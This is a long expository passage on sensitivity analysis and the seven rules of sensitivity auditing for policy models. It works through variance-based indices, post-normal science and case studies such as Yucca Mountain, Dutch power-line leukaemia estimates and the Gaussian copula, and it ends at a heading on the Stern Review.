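# Sensitivity auditing and responsible modelling: principles for models used in policy, and their application to AI forecasts

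## What a sensitivity analysis can and cannot show about a model

Sensitivity auditing examines mathematical models that governments, agencies or campaigners use to argue for a policy. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) set out its seven rules in *What do I make of your Latinorum?* The rules cover the model's equations, purpose and assumptions, and how its makers present the result. Sensitivity auditing extends sensitivity analysis, an older and more technical method that works out how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty of a model's result.

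A model is a set of equations or a simulation that turns inputs and assumptions into a numerical result. An epidemic model may give the number of hospital beds a city will need next month, and a transport model the benefit of a new road in pounds. A model becomes a policy model when somebody uses its results to support a public decision. Before a model can run, its makers have to supply the parameters, which are numbers the equations need but do not contain. Some parameters come from measurement, but others can only come from judgement. Saltelli and colleagues recount that the economist John Kay complained in 2011 that Britain's official scheme for assessing transport projects needed the value of people's time in 13 activities in 2053. Nobody can measure those values, so modellers have to assume them.

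### From uncertain inputs to an uncertain result

A model run with a single best guess for each parameter returns a single number, with no indication of how far off it might be. Uncertainty analysis produces a range of results instead. *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, which may reflect measurement error, natural variation or disagreement among experts. A computer then draws a random value for every input, runs the model and stores the result, and repeats this many times. The stored results form a distribution, from which the analyst can read an average and a range. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo sampling, and it works on almost any model that a computer can run often enough.

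Sensitivity analysis follows uncertainty analysis. It divides the spread of the results among the inputs, so the analyst can say, for instance, that one input alone accounts for 70% of the variation. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) insist on this order in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, since nobody can apportion an uncertainty before estimating it. They also point out that economists often write "sensitivity analysis" when they mean a check on how robust a conclusion is, which is really an uncertainty analysis. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone what the modeller did.

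If a sensitivity analysis shows that one parameter drives most of the spread in a model's output, a research budget should go towards measuring that parameter better. If another contributes almost nothing, the modeller can fix it at any reasonable value. If the result depends heavily on an input that everyone thought irrelevant, there may be an error in the code.

### Two indices, and an example where they disagree

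The most common way of dividing up the spread uses variance, the average squared distance of the results from their mean. Write Y for the model's result, X_i for one of its inputs, E for an average and V for a variance. The first-order index of the input is

S_i = V[E(Y | X_i)] / V(Y)

The inner part of the formula is the average result when X_i is held at one value and all the other inputs vary. Each value X_i could have gives its own average. If those averages differ a lot, X_i matters by itself, and their variance divided by the total variance is the share due to X_i alone. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) equivalently describes the index as the fraction of the variance that the analyst could expect to remove by fixing X_i. The idea goes back to a correlation ratio that the statistician Karl Pearson proposed in 1905, according to *An annotated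 timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024), and the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' built the modern version in 1993.

The first-order index misses interactions, which are effects that appear only when two or more inputs move together. Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli therefore proposed a companion in 1996, as *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) recounts. This is the total index:

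S_Ti = E[V(Y | X_~i)] / V(Y)

The total index measures everything X_i contributes to the output's variance, alone or in combination with other inputs. It is the variance that remains when only X_i varies and all the other inputs, written X_~i, are fixed, averaged over the possible settings of X_~i and divided by the total variance. The difference between the total index and the first-order index is the part due to interaction.

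Varying one input at a time can miss the effect of every input in a model. One example is a model whose result is the product of two independent inputs, Y = X₁·X₂, each equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The most natural check is to hold one input at 0, the centre of its range, and vary the other from −1 to 1. The result then stays at 0, whichever input is varied. An analyst who stopped there would report that neither input has any effect, even though the result can be anything from −1 to 1.

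Each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3. Because the inputs are independent and have zero means, the variance of their product is the product of their variances, 1/9. When X₁ is fixed at any value, the average output is that value times the mean of X₂, which is 0. This average is the same for every value of X₁, so the first-order index of X₁ is 0. For the total index, if X₂ is fixed and X₁ varies, the variance of the output is X₂² times 1/3. The average of X₂² is also 1/3, so the average remaining variance is 1/9. This is all of the output's variance, so the total index of X₁ is 1. By symmetry, X₂ also has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1.

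Both numbers are correct. Learning that X₁ is 0 makes the result certain, but learning that it is 1 raises the variance of the result from 1/9 to 1/3. Over all the values X₁ could take, the decreases and increases cancel exactly, so learning X₁ alone does not reduce the variance on average. Once X₂ is known, however, X₁ is the only remaining source of uncertainty.

The two total indices add up to 2 rather than 1. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) explains that each total index includes every interaction its input takes part in, so a sum over all the inputs counts the same interaction more than once. If the model simply adds its inputs, Y = X₁ + X₂, there is no interaction, and each input has a first-order index of 1/2 and a total index of 1/2. Varying one input at a time then gives a good picture of the model.

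Variance-based sensitivity indices are usually interpreted on the assumption that the inputs are independent. If the inputs are dependent, for example because a high value of one parameter makes a high value of another more likely, there is no unique way to divide the output variance among them, and the indices become ambiguous as measures of importance.

### One input at a time

Varying one input while holding the others at their central values is called one-at-a-time analysis. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain inputs together. Saltelli and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the one-at-a-time approach with an image from a book by Sam Savage, in which shaking ladders one by one does not show whether a scaffold made of coupled ladders is safe.

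Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave a geometric argument against the one-at-a-time method. The ranges of three inputs form a cube, in which each point is one combination of values. The analyst starts at the centre and moves along one axis at a time as far as the faces. Every point visited lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, and none is near a corner, where several inputs are extreme at once. The ball fills 52% of the cube with three inputs, but only 16% of the equivalent space with five and 0.25% with ten. These figures overstate how much the method covers, because the analyst explores only the axes within the ball.

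In a summary for lay readers, Saltelli (2016) described the ten-input case as total blindness about what the model does when its inputs move freely. That is too strong for linear models, which can be fully described with a handful of runs along the axes, as Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge. A ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 corners, and a thousand random draws also leave most of its volume empty, but they can reveal interactions because they land away from the axes. A one-at-a-time analysis may therefore be right about a particular model, but it cannot show whether it is, and few policy models are guaranteed to have inputs whose effects simply add up.

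Global methods, which vary all the inputs together, still account for only about a fifth of the published literature on sensitivity analysis by Tarantola and colleagues' count. Saltelli and colleagues offer several reasons why modellers keep varying one input at a time. When only one input moves, the cause of any change is obvious. Modellers also trust their central values and dislike straying far from them. Moving more inputs at once makes the program more likely to crash, although this also favours the global method, because crashes expose bugs. A less innocent reason is that the range of results may be embarrassingly wide if all the input uncertainty is carried through the model. A cost-benefit analysis that ranges from large losses to large gains is of little use to a minister who wants a reason to go ahead. The econometrician Edward Leamer suspected that this tempts modellers to understate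 the uncertainty of the inputs until the output looks presentable.

### The model and the world

Even when a modeller varies every input together and computes the sensitivity indices correctly, the analysis still describes only the model. Saltelli and colleagues quote a warning about this from Orrin Pilkey and Linda Pilkey-Jarvis, whose book *Useless Arithmetic* attacked the models behind environmental policy. Pilkey and Pilkey-Jarvis point out that the analyst determines the sensitivity of a parameter "in the equation", which need not be its sensitivity in nature. If the equation represents reality poorly, measuring that sensitivity is pointless.

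The results of a sensitivity analysis depend on the ranges the analyst chooses for the inputs. In the additive model above, each of the two inputs accounts for half of the variance. If a second analyst looks at the same evidence and decides that X₁ could lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the variance of X₁ rises from 1/3 to 4/3 and the total variance rises to 5/3. The share of X₁ then rises from 50% to 80%, even though neither the equation nor the world has changed.

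Practitioners find that most of the difficulty lies in setting the range of each parameter. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, ran seven global methods on three simulators of rivers and crops. The methods mostly agreed on which parameters mattered most, so the choice of method made less difference than a newcomer might fear. Setting the ranges was the critical step for all seven, and it took repeated discussions between the statisticians and the scientists who knew the simulators. Field data can guide those discussions for a river, but there are no such data for a parameter describing the year 2053.

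The range chosen for a model's input can be badly wrong, as it was for Yucca Mountain, the site in Nevada where the United States planned to bury radioactive waste. The safety assessment rested on a computer model with 286 component modules. The modellers allowed one key input, the speed at which water seeps down through the rock to the waste, to vary up to 1 millimetre a year. In 1996, scientists reported finding chlorine-36 at the depth of the repository. This isotope came from nuclear tests in the Pacific only a few decades earlier, so the water carrying it must have travelled at about 3,000 millimetres a year, as Saltelli (2017) recounts in *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?*. The model had treated the rock as a uniform mass, but water could run down through cracks and faults. A textbook global sensitivity analysis would have varied the seepage rate across its whole permitted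 range, in combination with the other inputs, without coming near the true figure.

An analyst can vary a model's structure as well as its numbers. The modeller can write several versions of the model, such as one with uniform rock and one with cracked rock, and let a random switch choose between them in each run, so that the choice of structure becomes another uncertain input. Tarantola and colleagues recommend this, and it lets the analysis cover more sources of uncertainty, but somebody still has to think of including the cracks. Saltelli and colleagues concede that a variance-based analysis succeeds only if the analyst has identified all the sources of uncertainty, and that in most cases nobody can prove this. They do not accept this as an excuse for skipping the analysis or doing it carelessly.

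Saltelli cites a conjecture by the ecologist Robert O'Neill that adding detail to a model reduces its error only up to a point. A model that is too simple errs because it leaves out features of the real system. But each added feature brings new parameters with their own uncertainty, and eventually the accumulated uncertainty outweighs the gain in realism. There are ways to find that point for a statistical model with plenty of data, but it is much harder to find for a model of something that has not happened yet.

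Modellers also tend to examine the uncertainties that are easy to express as a range, which may be the least relevant ones. The Dutch call this "lampposting", after the drunkard who looks for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there. Modellers cannot find out whether a model answers the right question by sampling from a probability distribution.

### Post-normal science and the extended peer community

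If the ranges, the structure and the question are all matters of judgement, it matters who makes those judgements. Lo Piano and colleagues list the decisions hidden in even a technically excellent analysis: which processes to include, at what scale, which inputs to treat as uncertain, and which distributions to give them. Disciplinary habit and vested interests can both bias these decisions. The designers of sensitivity auditing drew their response from post-normal science, an idea in the philosophy of science.

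Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, coined the term "post-normal science" as a play on Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", the routine puzzle-solving researchers do when they agree on the framework. They argued that normal science works well when the puzzle has an answer and little is at stake, but badly when "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". Their main example was sea-level rise from climate change. Every link in the causal chain was uncertain, whole cities were at risk, and rebuilding would take so long that governments could not wait until the facts were established.

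They drew the idea as a diagram with two axes, the uncertainty of the system and the stakes of the decision. Where both are low, applied science and its standard routines suffice. Professional consultancy occupies the middle, where a surgeon or senior engineer has to use judgement because no two cases are quite alike. Post-normal science lies beyond that, where either axis is high. The slogan is stricter, because it requires all four of its conditions to hold. A decision about a well-understood but very expensive dam could therefore qualify under the diagram, if its backers and opponents wanted different things, but not under the slogan. The diagram's broader definition covers a large part of public policy, which makes the label less informative than it sounds.

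Funtowicz and Ravetz's 1993 paper particularly criticises computer models, describing those available for such problems as "essentially untestable". Their inputs might be guesses collected from experts, and the only check on their outputs might be comparison with the outputs of other untestable models. This criticism is fair for some models. Saltelli admits that he once computed radiation doses to populations a hundred thousand years into the future, and he now regards such results as a fragile basis for a safety case. The criticism is much less fair for a model that forecasts something within a few months or years, because the forecast can be checked against what happens, provided it was stated clearly enough to be proved wrong.

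In ordinary science, specialists check each other's work. For post-normal problems, the philosophers Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed an "extended peer community" of everyone with a stake in the issue. Lo Piano and colleagues mention whistleblowers, investigative journalists and lay citizens alongside academics. Funtowicz and Ravetz argued for this partly on democratic grounds, but mainly as a way to improve quality. People who live with a problem know things that specialists do not, including which data are reliable locally and which questions nobody has asked. The best example Funtowicz and Ravetz give is Lyme disease, where local residents first spotted a pattern in vague symptoms that turned out to come from an unrecognised tick-borne illness. They answer the objection that residents are biased by self-interest by saying that experts are biased too, and less aware of it.

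The Lyme case is good evidence that outsiders can notice facts that professionals have missed, but it does not settle whether they can find the weak point in a model with 286 modules. At Yucca Mountain, the correction came from scientists who measured an isotope. Still, a geologist from outside the modelling team, or a well-digger, could have raised that kind of error by asking about cracks in the rock, without knowing anything about variance.

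Post-normal science has attracted criticism for thirty years. Some readers take its talk of many legitimate perspectives as relativism, the view that one opinion is as good as another. Kovacic and Funtowicz, in *Post-Normal Science*, call this a misunderstanding because a complex problem can need several kinds of knowledge without every claim about it being equally sound. Funtowicz (2021) presents the approach as a complement to ordinary science and expertise, not a replacement.

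The objections to the extended peer community are more practical and harder to answer. In *Post-normal science 30 years on*, Kovacic and Biggeri (2023) report two from sympathetic scholars. The first is that the concept is too generic to guide anyone who wants to set up such a community. The second is that if some participants have more power than others, the process can make the dominant view look democratically agreed. The definitions leave room for both problems. In 1993 the community was everyone with a stake in the issue, but by 2012, when Saltelli and colleagues made it a precondition of sensitivity auditing, it was everyone who wanted to help resolve the issue. Those can be very different groups, since the people with the most at stake may not have time to take part, while an industry opposed to a regulation will find someone to send.

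## The seven rules of sensitivity auditing and where they came from

Complaints about models that nobody could check are a generation older than sensitivity auditing. In 1988 the American mathematician Saunders Mac Lane wrote to *Science* about the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna. He objected that its researchers built huge scenarios of the future from equations whose predictions nobody could compare with facts, and then combined these models by "feeding the output of one such model as input into another equally unverified model".

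Errors can grow quickly along such a chain. If each of four models may be wrong by a factor of two, and their results multiply, the final figure may be wrong by a factor of sixteen. An error in the first model is hard to notice because most readers see only the last result. Saltelli and colleagues count Mac Lane's letters among the earliest warnings about the misuse of models. Their rules grew partly out of Dutch and Belgian attempts to examine such chains piece by piece.

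### Listing and scoring assumptions

The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, now called PBL, also relied on chains of models. According to *Goals and use*, PBL calculates its environmental indicators by running scenarios for population and economic growth through several loosely linked models, often with analysts from different disciplines working on each. One model's output often does not fit the input the next one needs, so someone has to make further assumptions to connect them.

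Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2005), in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*, devised a procedure for the agency and tried it on two of its indicators. The analyst first lists the assumptions in the calculation, including unwritten ones. Experts then score how well supported each one is. The scoring comes from NUSAP, Funtowicz and Ravetz's notation, which gives each number a unit, a spread, an expert assessment and a "pedigree" score for the process behind it. A sensitivity analysis shows how much each assumption affects the result. The analyst then revises the calculation, starting with the assumptions that have weak support and a strong influence, and either replaces them or reruns the calculation with alternatives. Finally, the analyst publishes the weak points and the alternatives with the result.

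The procedure needs both scores because an assumption is a problem only when it is poorly supported and the result depends substantially on it.

### Power lines and childhood leukaemia

In 2000 the Dutch government's health advisers reported a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines. The environment ministry asked RIVM, the national public health institute, how many cases the lines would cause if the association were causal. RIVM's researchers estimated the width of the strips along the lines where the magnetic field had a given strength, and counted the homes in each strip. From the number of homes they estimated the number of residents, and from that the number of children. They then applied the increase in risk that international studies had found at each field strength. The result was 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, compared with about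 110 childhood leukaemia cases a year in the whole country.

Some years later, *Onzekerheden en aannames in kwantitatieve analyse gezondheidsrisico van hoogspanningslijnen* (de Jong, Wardekker and van der Sluijs, 2010) listed 35 assumptions behind this figure. Only seven were part of RIVM's own calculation. The other 28 preceded it, and many of them were inherited with the risk figures RIVM had taken from epidemiologists. They included the assumptions that the original researchers had measured the fields correctly and that nothing else about life near a power line explained the illness.

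Six experts then met for a workshop. Each picked the nine assumptions that seemed to affect the result most, and the group merged the lists into one ranking. They then scored the assumptions from 0 to 4 on six aspects of support, such as plausibility and agreement among specialists, and separately on influence. The top five were as follows.

| Rank | Assumption | Median support (0 weak, 4 strong) | Influence, as scored |
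|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lines' magnetic fields cause leukaemia | 1.5 | Very high |
| 2 | The lines are the main reason why some children have more exposure than others | 3 | High |
| 3 | Long-term average exposure is what does the damage | 0.5 | Very high |
| 4 | The effect has a threshold | 0.5 | Very high |
| 5 | The current in the year before diagnosis is typical of the period when the disease developed | 3 | Low |

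Saltelli and colleagues report that the assumptions with the greatest expected influence also had the weakest support. This is true of the third and fourth assumptions and roughly true of the first, which all six experts gave the lowest possible mark for agreement among specialists. It is not true of the second, which had good support overall although most of the experts found it speculative, or of the fifth, which the group voted into the top five and then judged to have little influence.

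Three other assumptions in the top nine were irrelevant to the calculation. The workshop participants could not settle one of these because none of them had the right expertise, and an epidemiologist later dismissed it in an interview. Even people who know the model evidently can't guess reliably how much an assumption influences the result, which is a good reason to test influence with a sensitivity analysis rather than a vote.

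The workshop also fell well short of an extended peer community. Three of the six participants came from KEMA, the engineering firm that had calculated the magnetic fields, and one came from RIVM. The other two were a member of the Health Council's staff and van der Sluijs. Nobody attended as a resident of a house near a power line. But several participants gave low scores to work that they or their employers had done, which makes those scores more convincing.

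In the abstract of the study's journal version, reprinted in De Ridder's *Overview of the epidemiologic studies on the health effects of ELF magnetic*, de Jong and colleagues call any quantification of the risk premature but consider the government's precautionary policy adequate. The government had advised local authorities to avoid new situations in which children would spend long periods in the strongest part of the field. Authorities can follow this advice without knowing whether the toll is half a case a year or none. The top-ranked assumption also remained unresolved. In *Power lines and health part I* (2018), the Health Council of the Netherlands reported indications of a causal link but no proof, and advised continuing the precautions.

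### The price of a nuclear accident

The Belgian exercise went less well for the modellers. ExternE, a research project on the hidden costs of energy, had tried to calculate what a large nuclear accident would cost society, to help make the argument over nuclear power more objective. Laes, Meskens and van der Sluijs (2011), in *On the contribution of external cost calculations to energy system governance*, broke the calculation into 30 steps and assumptions. Stakeholders picked the six most contentious in an internet survey. Stakeholders and experts then scored those six at a workshop and found them generally not very plausible, open to disagreement and heavily dependent on the circumstances in which the analysts had worked.

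Later accounts describe this slightly more dramatically. Lo Piano and colleagues credit the workshop participants with finding all 30 assumptions, and Saltelli and colleagues write that stakeholders substantially rejected the model as a policy tool. Laes and colleagues themselves conclude that the accident figure has limited validity and usability. The panel scored only the six assumptions that people already disputed most, so low scores were likely. Even so, a cost estimate cannot settle a public argument if the people arguing do not believe its main assumptions.

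### The seven rules

Van der Sluijs worked on all three of these projects before joining Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and Funtowicz to write the rules. The rules appeared as a preprint in 2012 and in a journal article by Saltelli and colleagues in 2013. Their wording has changed since. The table lists the 2012 names, slightly shortened, beside paraphrases of the questions that Lo Piano and colleagues attached to them in 2022.

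| Rule | Name in 2012 | Question in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check against rhetorical use of modelling | Would a simpler model do, and are people stretching the results beyond their intended range? |
| 2 | Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude | What did the modellers assume, openly or tacitly? |
| 3 | Detect garbage in, garbage out | Did anyone shrink the input uncertainty to make the result look firm, or inflate it to prevent regulation? |
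| 4 | Find sensitive assumptions before these find you | Did the modellers test the result before publishing it? |
| 5 | Aim for transparency | Is the model a black box? |
| 6 | Do the right sums | Is this the right problem, seen from more than one side? |
| 7 | Focus the analysis on the key question | Are the uncertainty and sensitivity analyses thorough and up to date? |

### Rule 1: rhetorical use

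The 2012 paper takes its title from Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, in which a priest tries to confuse a young man called Renzo with Latin, and Renzo asks what he is supposed to make of it. Saltelli and colleagues think that some people use mathematics in the same way. This is easier with models that have many parameters. Hornberger and Spear warned in 1981 that "judicious fiddling" can make such a model produce virtually any behaviour its makers want, with parameter values that look plausible. Saltelli and Funtowicz restated the rules for policy readers in 2014 in *When All Models Are Wrong*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Because models can be manipulated in this way, they want an auditor to ask who owns the model, what the owner's interests are and whether the model is in proportion to the task.

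The best-known example is the Gaussian copula, a formula that banks used before the 2008 financial crisis to price bundles of up to 2,000 mortgages. A bundle's value depended on how many borrowers would default together. David X. Li's formula reduced the relationship between defaults to a correlation coefficient for each pair of mortgages.

A made-up bundle of 2,000 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, shows how much the coefficient matters. If the defaults are independent, about 100 borrowers will default, give or take 10 or 20, and there is almost no chance that more than 200 will. If the coefficient is 0.5 for every pair, the average is still 100, but the chance of more than 200 defaults rises to about 15%. An investor who loses money only after the 200th default is almost perfectly safe in the first case but runs a serious risk in the second.

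Analysts estimated the coefficient from a short run of data covering years when the housing market was rising and few borrowers defaulted at the same time. When the market turned, the estimate was worthless. Taken alone, this could be an honest mistake about a parameter. Saltelli and Funtowicz treat it as rhetorical use because the economist Joseph Stiglitz charged that part of the purpose of these models was to get the top credit rating for as much of a bad mortgage as possible. An auditor with access to the equations and data could have seen how short the data series was, but not why the bankers accepted it.

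Saltelli and Funtowicz argue that a model also fails this rule if well-informed non-experts cannot assess it, since nobody can then tell what biases it contains. Their example is the Yucca Mountain safety model, whose 286 modules made it incomprehensible even to experts. The 2022 questions about size and scope are easier to answer than the earlier ones about interests, because an auditor can build a simpler model and compare the results but usually has to infer motives.

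### Rule 2: assumption hunting

Modellers may not know everything they assumed, so asking them is not enough. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) quotes the philosopher Elijah Millgram's remark that the people who produced a model will normally have forgotten many of its assumptions, and could recover them only by redoing the work. An auditor has to go through the calculation and look for every coefficient that needed a value before the model could run, and for everything the modellers left out as irrelevant.

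Many of these values exist only because the software requires them. John Kay also noted that British transport planners had to supply the average number of people per car in 2035 for different times of day. Every cell in the spreadsheet had to be filled, with a guess if necessary.

A model fails the rule when its result depends on an assumption that its makers did not declare. The power-line estimate did badly by that standard. Saltelli and colleagues note that RIVM had not stated all its assumptions explicitly, and that the most problematic ones were hidden in numbers from another discipline. RIVM did, however, state the most important assumption, that the fields cause the disease.

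An auditor hunting for assumptions cannot know when the list is complete, even after finding 35, and many of those found will be harmless. A hostile auditor could make any model look absurd by reading out the full list, so scoring the assumptions, as the Kloprogge procedure does, matters as much as listing them.

### Rule 3: garbage in, garbage out

Programmers say "garbage in, garbage out" when bad data produce bad results. Saltelli and colleagues, following Funtowicz and Ravetz, use the phrase for work in which analysts have to suppress the uncertainty of the inputs "lest outputs become indeterminate". By contrast, a conclusion meets Edward Leamer's two conditions if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of answers is still narrow enough to be useful. Many honestly built models cannot meet both conditions.

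The easiest sign of suppressed uncertainty to spot is spurious precision, stating a result more exactly than its uncertainty allows. Saltelli and Funtowicz illustrate it with a museum guard who tells visitors that a fossil is 60 million and nine years old, because it was 60 million years old when he started the job. RIVM's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 cases a year also looks too exact, because the true number is zero if the fields are harmless. RIVM included that caveat with its estimate, so anyone who quoted the estimate without it would be at fault.

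People who want a decision tend to understate uncertainty, while those who want to prevent one have an interest in exaggerating it. Saltelli and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which exaggerated doubts about whether smoking damages health, as the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway have documented. They also cite David Michaels, a former US official, on manufacturers who fought a stricter limit on workers' exposure to the metal beryllium by playing up the uncertainty in the evidence. The 2012 paper discusses such cases under rule 3, although its definition of garbage in, garbage out covers only uncertainty that modellers hide. By 2022 the rule's wording also covered exaggerated uncertainty. Lo Piano and colleagues suggested in 2023 that hiding uncertainty is probably more common than exaggerating it.

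An auditor cannot tell from the width of a range whether someone has exaggerated or understated the uncertainty, because either a wide or a narrow range may be honest. The auditor has to ask for the evidence behind both ends of the range, whether a regulator proposes a narrow one or a manufacturer proposes a wide one.

### Rule 4: finding sensitive assumptions first

Peter Kennedy's econometrics textbook contains ten commandments, one of which is to confess in the presence of sensitivity. The corollary is to anticipate criticism. Modellers who disclose that their result depends on one disputed number can explain why they chose it, but if an opponent discovers the dependence first, readers will question the modellers' motives and may dismiss the rest of the work. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, had this problem when its sensitivity analysis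 appeared only after a critic had attacked its discount rates.

Saltelli and colleagues retell an example about AIDS from Pilkey and Pilkey-Jarvis. In 2003 a South African activist argued in a British newspaper that models used by the United Nations might have distorted the extent of the epidemic. One model had put AIDS deaths in South Africa in 1999 at 250,000, in a year when 375,000 people died there of all causes. Other models gave 143,000 and 92,000. Saltelli and colleagues blame the lack of a simple reality check and point out that malaria research may have lost funding to AIDS as a result.

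The check is good, but it does not show that the epidemic was small. Even 92,000 deaths would be about a quarter of the total. AIDS deaths are also hard to count, because the disease weakens the immune system and the patient then dies of something else. The spread between the three models is more informative, since comparing them before publication would have shown that the choice of model could change the answer by a factor of nearly three.

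Modellers break this rule when they publish a policy conclusion without a sound sensitivity analysis. Saltelli and Funtowicz argue in *Issues in Science and Technology* that readers should treat such a conclusion as suspicious until the modellers have explained why they did not need the analysis.

### Rule 5: transparency

Saltelli and colleagues take their standard of openness from guidelines that the US Office of Management and Budget issued in 2002. Under these guidelines, an outsider should be able to repeat an agency's analysis with the same data and model, and so find out how much the result depends on the agency's choices. Saltelli and Funtowicz add that people with a stake in the result should be able to understand it. They conclude that simple models are better for assessing policies, and would keep complicated ones for research.

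Refusing access to data can do more damage than anything the data might reveal. After their emails were leaked in 2009, British climate scientists declined to release more of their data, saying the law did not require it. In 2012 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, criticised that use of the law as a failure to respect a basic principle of science.

Making a model open does not guarantee that anyone will check it. Saltelli and colleagues admit that researchers have little incentive to reproduce each other's models and do so only when an issue is already controversial. By then the people with the most reason to examine a model are often parties to the dispute, and some of them may be more interested in causing delay than in finding the answer.

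In 2006 the Office of Management and Budget proposed a bulletin on how federal agencies should assess risks. One critic, Robert Shull, complained in *Nature* that it would bog down regulation in the name of transparency. Saltelli and colleagues, who wrote the rules, accept that a demand for transparency can be a pretext for slowing regulation, but say that they will "mostly embrace" transparency all the same. Saltelli and Funtowicz make a similar admission about sensitivity audits in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They answer that regulators should develop their models openly from the start rather than shield them from scrutiny.

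That answer is only partly convincing. An open model is easier for a determined opponent to attack, because anyone who can change the inputs can produce a different conclusion, and a large company can afford to do this for years. Rule 3 offers some protection, since a challenger who changes an input also has to justify the new value. But the seven rules give a regulator no way to judge when the scrutiny has gone on long enough.

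### Rule 6: the right sums

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin observed that choosing the right calculation is much harder than doing it correctly. Statisticians call a false alarm a type-one error and a missed danger a type-two error. Answering the wrong question is a type-three error, which careful calculation cannot fix.

Saltelli and Funtowicz give an example from research on flooding by the geographer Stuart Lane and colleagues. For years, experts had modelled the flow of a stream and compared the costs and benefits of flood defences. When local people joined the modelling, the group proposed holding the water back upstream instead. The earlier models could hardly have suggested this, because they contained a routine that filled in every hollow in the landscape so that all the water would run downhill. The routine looked like technical tidying, but it removed the places where water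 might collect, and so removed a policy option. This example is better evidence for the extended peer community than the power-line workshop, because the local people changed what the model was for.

Saltelli and colleagues also cite the overlooked cracks at Yucca Mountain under this rule. The 2012 paper gives the model's range for the percolation rate as 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year, while Saltelli later gave it as 0.01 to 1 millimetre. Both accounts put the corrected figure at about three metres a year and describe the gap as four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000. But three metres is 3,000 times the top of the range and 150,000 or 300,000 times the bottom, depending on the account, so "four orders" is a fair description only when measured from somewhere in the middle.

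The comparison may also mix two quantities. The radioactive chlorine in the rock showed how fast the quickest water had travelled, whereas a percolation rate normally measures how much water passes through a given area in a year. Water can move quickly down a crack even when there is very little of it. Whatever the exact factor, the model still left out the cracks, so its range was based on a wrong description of how water moves through the rock.

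Yucca Mountain fits the rule less well than the floods do. Its modellers asked the right question, whether the waste would stay where they put it, but they misunderstood the rock, and a hunt for assumptions might have exposed that error. Lo Piano and colleagues distinguished the two rules more clearly in 2023, explaining that rule 6 has more to do with political and ideological worldviews. On their reading, the auditor should find out who would gain and who would lose from a policy, and make sure the analysis includes the losers' concerns. If a village has to move to make way for a dam, a model that reports only the value of the electricity would fail rule 6, however accurate the figure.

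### Rule 7: one focused, global analysis

The last rule calls for the global sensitivity analysis described earlier, with some added conditions. Saltelli and colleagues want a single analysis of the one result on which the policy argument rests, covering the whole chain of models. Testing each sub-model separately misses the interactions between them, where Mac Lane's chains are most vulnerable. Saltelli and colleagues also object to repeating the analysis for each scenario, and would instead treat the choice of scenario as one more uncertain input, varied along with the rest.

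The power-line estimate shows what difference this makes. In simplified form, the number of extra cases is

C = N × I × (R − 1)

where N is the number of exposed children, I is the normal yearly rate of leukaemia and R is the factor by which the field multiplies the risk. If the field is harmless, R is 1 and C is zero, however many children live near the lines. An analyst who takes the causal link for granted may conclude that the priority is to count the children more accurately. An analyst who includes the link as a yes-or-no input will see that the count matters only if the answer is yes.

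One argument against merging scenarios in this way is that the analyst has to give each of them a probability. If the analyst gives the causal link a 50% chance of being real, the average result is a little over 0.2 cases a year, which nobody on either side of the argument believes. A minister might learn more from two separate results, one with the causal link and one without, and a statement that scientists have not yet settled which is right. RIVM gave its minister only one of the two results and left the minister to infer the other.

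Modellers fail rule 7 if they vary one input at a time from a baseline. Saltelli and Funtowicz add that the baseline is itself an assumption. It may be an average of measurements, an expert's opinion or another model's output, and its errors carry over into any analysis that always starts from it. The 2022 wording requires thorough, state-of-the-art analyses but no longer includes focus, so a team could now technically comply with excellent analyses of a dozen minor outputs.

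### Who carries out an audit, and when

Saltelli and Funtowicz compare sensitivity auditing to a tax audit. A sensitivity audit takes place after the developers have finished their work, when somebody wants to use the model for policy, and is meant to keep the people who do the calculations honest. This is hard to reconcile with rule 4, which modellers can follow only by examining their own work before they publish. In practice, people use the same checklist to examine their own models and to inspect those of others.

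Lo Piano and colleagues expect both sides of a dispute to use sensitivity auditing. One side may follow the rules to build a model it can defend, and the other may use them to show that the model is biased or irrelevant. They see this as an advantage because each side then has to engage with the other's evidence instead of dismissing it. Sensitivity auditing differs here from a tax audit, in which the inspector is not usually a business rival of the taxpayer and works from a code that states what is owed. The seven rules don't define what counts as passing, so two auditors with different sympathies could examine the same model and reach opposite verdicts.

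To make up for this, Saltelli and colleagues propose in their 2012 paper that the organisers first identify the people with a relevant interest, then bring them together in focus groups, citizens' juries or workshops, or interview them individually. Participants would receive the general idea first, then as much technical detail as each of them wants. Saltelli and colleagues call their rules a minimum of due diligence. They concede that a diligent auditor may still miss a major blunder, and that in a dispute over values the rules themselves may become a casualty of the power struggle.

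## What audits of published models and indicators found

Saltelli and his colleagues began auditing other people's models before they had drawn up their seven rules for doing so. Their first audit, in 2010, dealt with a dispute among climate economists. By 2022 they had also audited an environmental indicator, an international school test, a plan for feeding the world, and several groups of models of diet and water. They worked mostly from published documents, usually after other critics had objected. Some of the people responsible for the models and indicators replied.

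### The Stern Review

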